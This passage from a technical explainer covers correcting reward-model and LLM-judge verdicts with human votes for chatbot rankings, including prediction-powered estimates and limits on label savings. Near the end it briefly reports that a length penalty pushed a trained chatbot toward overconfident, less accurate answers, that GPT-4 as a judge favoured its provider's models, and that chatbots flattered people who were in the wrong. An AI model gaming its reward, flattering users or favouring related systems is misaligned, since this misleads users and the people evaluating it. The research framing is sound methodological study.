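With this weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the votes alone. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the votes, so this holds only approximately in small samples.

### A worked example

Suppose the reward model prefers A on 62% of 5,000 prompts. On 200 other prompts it prefers A 63% of the time, while people prefer A 55% of the time, and the two disagree on 30% of the prompts. These figures fix the whole table for the 200 prompts:

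| | Reward model prefers A | Reward model prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| People prefer B | 38 | 52 | 90 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The plain correction gives 62% + (55% − 63%) = 54%. Its standard error is

√(0.236/5,000 + 0.294/200) = 3.9 percentage points.

The votes alone give 55% with a standard error of √(0.248/200) = 3.5 points. So adding 5,000 prompts has made the estimate worse.

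The table shows why the reward model deserves less weight. When it prefers A, people agree 70% of the time (88 of 126). When it prefers B, people still prefer A 30% of the time (22 of 74). A switch in the reward model's verdict therefore changes the chance of a vote for A by 40 percentage points, not 100. Dividing by 1 + 200/5,000 gives a weight of about 0.39, and the weighted estimate is

0.39 × 62% + (55% − 0.39 × 63%) = 54.6%,

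with a standard error of about 3.25 points. To match that precision with votes alone, the evaluator would need 234 votes, so the reward model's 5,000 verdicts are worth about 34 votes.

The same estimate can be written as 55% + 0.39 × (62% − 63%). Here the win rate comes from the votes, and the reward model only shows whether the 200 prompts happened to suit A better than the other 5,000. They did, slightly, so the estimate falls a little.

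The reward model's uncorrected 62% has a standard error of only 0.7 points but is probably about 8 points too high. The corrected figure reflects the uncertainty better, but its 95% interval runs from 48% to 61%, so it doesn't show which system is better. If the true win rate is 54.6%, getting an interval that just excludes 50% would take about 450 votes without the reward model and 390 with it.

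For two closely matched systems, the plain correction helps only if the reward model disagrees with voters on less than about a quarter of the prompts. The best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested, Athene-RM-70B, disagreed with a third of the votes. An evaluator correcting a reward model should therefore use the weighted form.

*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) proposes a related method for certifying that one system meets a required standard. The method adjusts how much it relies on the automatic evaluator as it gathers evidence of the evaluator's accuracy, and falls back on human data if the evaluator is poor. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate. In the example, the reward model scores A higher on 80% of the prompts where people prefer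 A and on 42% of those where people prefer B. Using rates measured on another pair of systems would be risky, because a reward model that is biased toward one system has different error rates for different pairs.

### Ranking more than two systems

For a full ranking, Boyeau and colleagues put the same correction inside a Bradley-Terry fit. Let ℓ be the usual Bradley-Terry loss for one battle. The fit then minimises

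(1/n) Σ [ℓ(human vote) − λ ℓ(judge's verdict)] + (λ/N) Σ ℓ(judge's verdict),

where the first sum covers the battles with human votes and the second covers the rest. One λ serves the whole ranking. Dorner and colleagues point out that choosing the best weights separately for each pair would be more precise but could produce an inconsistent result, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

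Boyeau and colleagues tested the fit on about 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 systems. In each of 250 random splits, they kept only a small number of the votes and used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on all the battles. The corrected ranking matched the ranking from all the votes better than a ranking from the small sample alone did. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts helped as much as collecting 20 to 25% more votes, and the gain ranged from 20 to 35% across the LLM judges they tried. They did not test a reward model, but the votes and reward scores that Frick and colleagues collected for 20 systems would be enough to do so.

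The method depends on drawing the human sample from the same source as the other prompts. In an experiment with image classifiers, Boyeau and colleagues deliberately labelled an unrepresentative set of pictures. The 90% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy only 50% of the time with 50 labels and 16% with 500. Coverage fell with more labels because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. Reweighting the labelled pictures to match the rest raised coverage to at least 91%, but this requires knowing or estimating how the two sets differ.

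Existing Arena votes are therefore a poor sample for correcting reward scores on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard prompts. The evaluator needs new votes on a random selection of the benchmark's own prompts and answers. The method also corrects the ranking towards the preferences of whoever voted, so if the voters like long answers and bold text, the corrected ranking will favour systems that produce them.

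### Why the saving is limited

How many votes could a better judge save? Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate if it treats the judge as a black box and samples prompts at random. Even with unlimited extra prompts, the judge multiplies the value of the human sample by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the worked example ρ² is 0.15, so the most the reward model could do is make 200 votes worth 236.

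Their best-known result limits how much a judge can help when it is no better than the system it judges. Suppose the system succeeds at a task with probability b, and the judge's verdict on its success is correct with probability a. If a is at least 0.5 but no higher than b, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most double the effective size of the human sample, so it saves at most half of the human labels.

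A short argument shows where the one half comes from. The judge's mistakes are missed failures and false alarms, while the system's failures are either missed or caught. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system has failures, it must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches failures. So when it reports a failure, it is right at most half the time. For yes-or-no verdicts that are positively correlated,

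ρ² = [P(failure | judged a failure) − P(failure | judged a success)] × [P(judged a failure | failure) − P(judged a failure | success)].

The first bracket is at most one half and the second is at most one, so ρ² cannot exceed one half.

If a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge flags all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, the judge is right 90% of the time. The two brackets are 0.5 and 0.89, so ρ² = 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that marks every answer correct is also right 90% of the time but saves no labels, so high agreement alone is a poor guide to how many labels a judge can save.

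Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can still overrate or underrate a system by as much as 10 points. If nothing more is known about the judge's errors, its uncorrected ranking of two systems is guaranteed to be correct only when their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

In their experiments, the gain rarely reached a factor of two. With several strong language models as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain exceeded two only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judged in place of human experts, the gain came close to two for some systems but never reached it.

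### Does the limit apply to reward models?

The factor-of-two result does not cover the worked example, because the reward model agrees with people 70% of the time, which is higher than A's win rate of 55% among people. The same will be true of most comparisons between close systems, because a system's win rate depends on its opponent as much as on its own ability, and is near 50% when the two are close.

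The more general limit, 1/(1 − ρ²), does apply, and it is stricter here. If two systems are evenly matched and the reward model also favors each one half the time, then ρ = 2 × agreement − 1. The table shows the resulting limits for several levels of agreement with single votes.

| Agreement with votes | Most that 200 votes can be worth |
|---|---|
| 66.6% (Athene-RM-70B in Frick and colleagues' test) | 225 |
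| 70% | 238 |
| 79.6% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese prompts only) | 308 |
| 85.4% | 400 |

The two measured figures come from many pairs of systems, some of which are easy to tell apart, so agreement is probably lower when two systems are closely matched.

Better reward models can't remove this limit, because no judge can predict every vote when voters disagree. If voters split 70 to 30 on each prompt, even a perfect judge's verdicts on any number of prompts would be worth at most 38 extra votes in a sample of 200. Disagreement among voters probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments with GPT-4-type judges. Boyeau and colleagues used single Arena votes, while Dorner and colleagues used the majority of the expert votes and dropped ties, which removed some of the noise that no judge can predict.

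The limit of two rises to 2/ε if the judge makes mistakes only ε times as often as the system, so a judge that makes half as many could in principle save three quarters of the labels. A judge can make fewer mistakes than the system when the system is weak or when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Another way around the limits, which Dorner and colleagues mention, is to train a specialised evaluator for tasks with plenty of data. A reward model is such an evaluator, but its agreement with votes has so far been too low for a large saving.

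An evaluator can also use the size of the reward model's score gap instead of only its sign. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on MMLU, a judge's probabilities always saved more labels than its yes-or-no verdicts. A reward model already produces score gaps, but an evaluator would first have to convert gaps in the thousands to a sensible scale, preferably with separate votes. Sampling more heavily from some kinds of prompts can also help. When Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 subjects in MMLU separately, the gain rose in most of them but still seldom exceeded two.

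### Correcting for named features instead

The limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the judge's errors. Huang and colleagues' length correction needs no votes because it assumes that quality is unrelated to length. If that is roughly true, the correction can remove a bias that hundreds of votes could measure only roughly, but more data won't reveal the mistake if the assumption is false.

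An evaluator can combine the two approaches by first correcting the scores for length and then using the corrected verdicts in the weighted estimate. If the length correction brings the verdicts closer to the votes, ρ² rises and the estimate gives the reward model more weight. If it moves them further away, the weight falls and the estimate gets only a little worse. Comparing ρ² before and after any correction is a simple way to test it, at least if the aim is to predict votes.

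A correction for one feature can also have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, with a penalty for each token in an answer. The largest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted the pressure of training from length to confidence.

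They also prove that no measure computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish such a shift from a real improvement. Distinguishing them requires looking at what a system produces after training on the corrected reward.

This does not directly matter for ranking finished systems, because their answers already exist and correcting the scores cannot make any of them more confident. Lamparth and colleagues therefore exclude Chatbot Arena and length-controlled AlpacaEval from their proof, since both evaluate what the systems actually write.

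Removing one bias can make a ranking worse, even without any training. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but the reward model gives A an undeserved 0.4 points for long answers and B an undeserved 0.3 for sounding confident. A leads by 0.1. After a perfect correction for length, B leads by 0.3, because A's length bonus no longer offsets B's confidence bonus.

Related features can cause a similar problem. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight chatbots to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. If a reward model's typical score rises by 0.001 per character, a length correction would raise these flattering answers by about 0.12 points relative to the more critical ones, which is a small effect in the wrong direction.

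The substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe becomes a real concern once developers train against a corrected ranking or the reward model behind it. A leaderboard that corrects only for length could then fill up with chatbots that give short, overconfident answers. Fresh human votes would reveal this because they measure the reward model's total error, not just the part due to length.

### Fitting biases and abilities together

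Correcting features one at a time also ignores how they overlap. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate several biases and the systems' abilities in a single model. For pairs of answers, it extends the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ( θ_A − θ_B + γ + a_A − a_B + βz ).

Here θ is a system's ability, γ is the judge's preference for an answer's position, a is the judge's affinity for a system, and z is the standardised difference in length. A companion formula handles grades on a scale and includes the judge's severity. The model fits both kinds of data at once.

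The correction model was fitted to GPT-4's judgments on MT-Bench. GPT-4's preference for models from its own provider was estimated at 0.41, enough to turn an even match into a 60% win rate. The length effect was 0.16, which gives an answer one standard deviation longer a 54% win rate in an otherwise even match. The corrected ranking and an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so they disagreed on one pair of systems in ten.

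Katoch and colleagues do not compare either ranking with human votes, so these results don't show which is better. They found that the full model recovered the true order of 30 simulated systems from fewer comparisons than simple averages needed, but real biases may not follow the formula as closely as simulated ones. They also report that models from GPT-4's provider moved up after the correction, which is puzzling because removing a judge's favouritism should move them down.

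For each system, the formula contains only the sum of ability and affinity, θ + a, so a single judge's verdicts cannot separate ability from favouritism. If GPT-4 was the only judge, as the description of the data suggests, the estimate of 0.41 must depend on the model's other assumptions, such as its penalty on large values.

The model's length term would carry over to reward models, and an evaluator could add terms for bold text, lists or confident wording. The position term would be unnecessary because a reward model scores each answer separately. Severity cancels out when one reward model scores every system on the same prompts.

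Affinity is the most important term for a case like Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, and the one that cannot be identified from a reward model's scores alone. The remedy is to add human votes to the fit and treat people as a judge with no affinities. But if the reward model can have a separate affinity for every system, some set of affinities will explain any result. Its verdicts then provide no information about ability, and the human votes alone determine the ranking.

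The reward model becomes useful again if the evaluator restricts the affinities, for example by assuming that all systems trained on a reward model's labels share the same one. The evaluator could then use votes on a few of those systems to correct the scores of the rest. The assumption may be wrong, as it may be for length, but the evaluator can test it by fitting without one system's votes and checking whether the corrected scores predict them.
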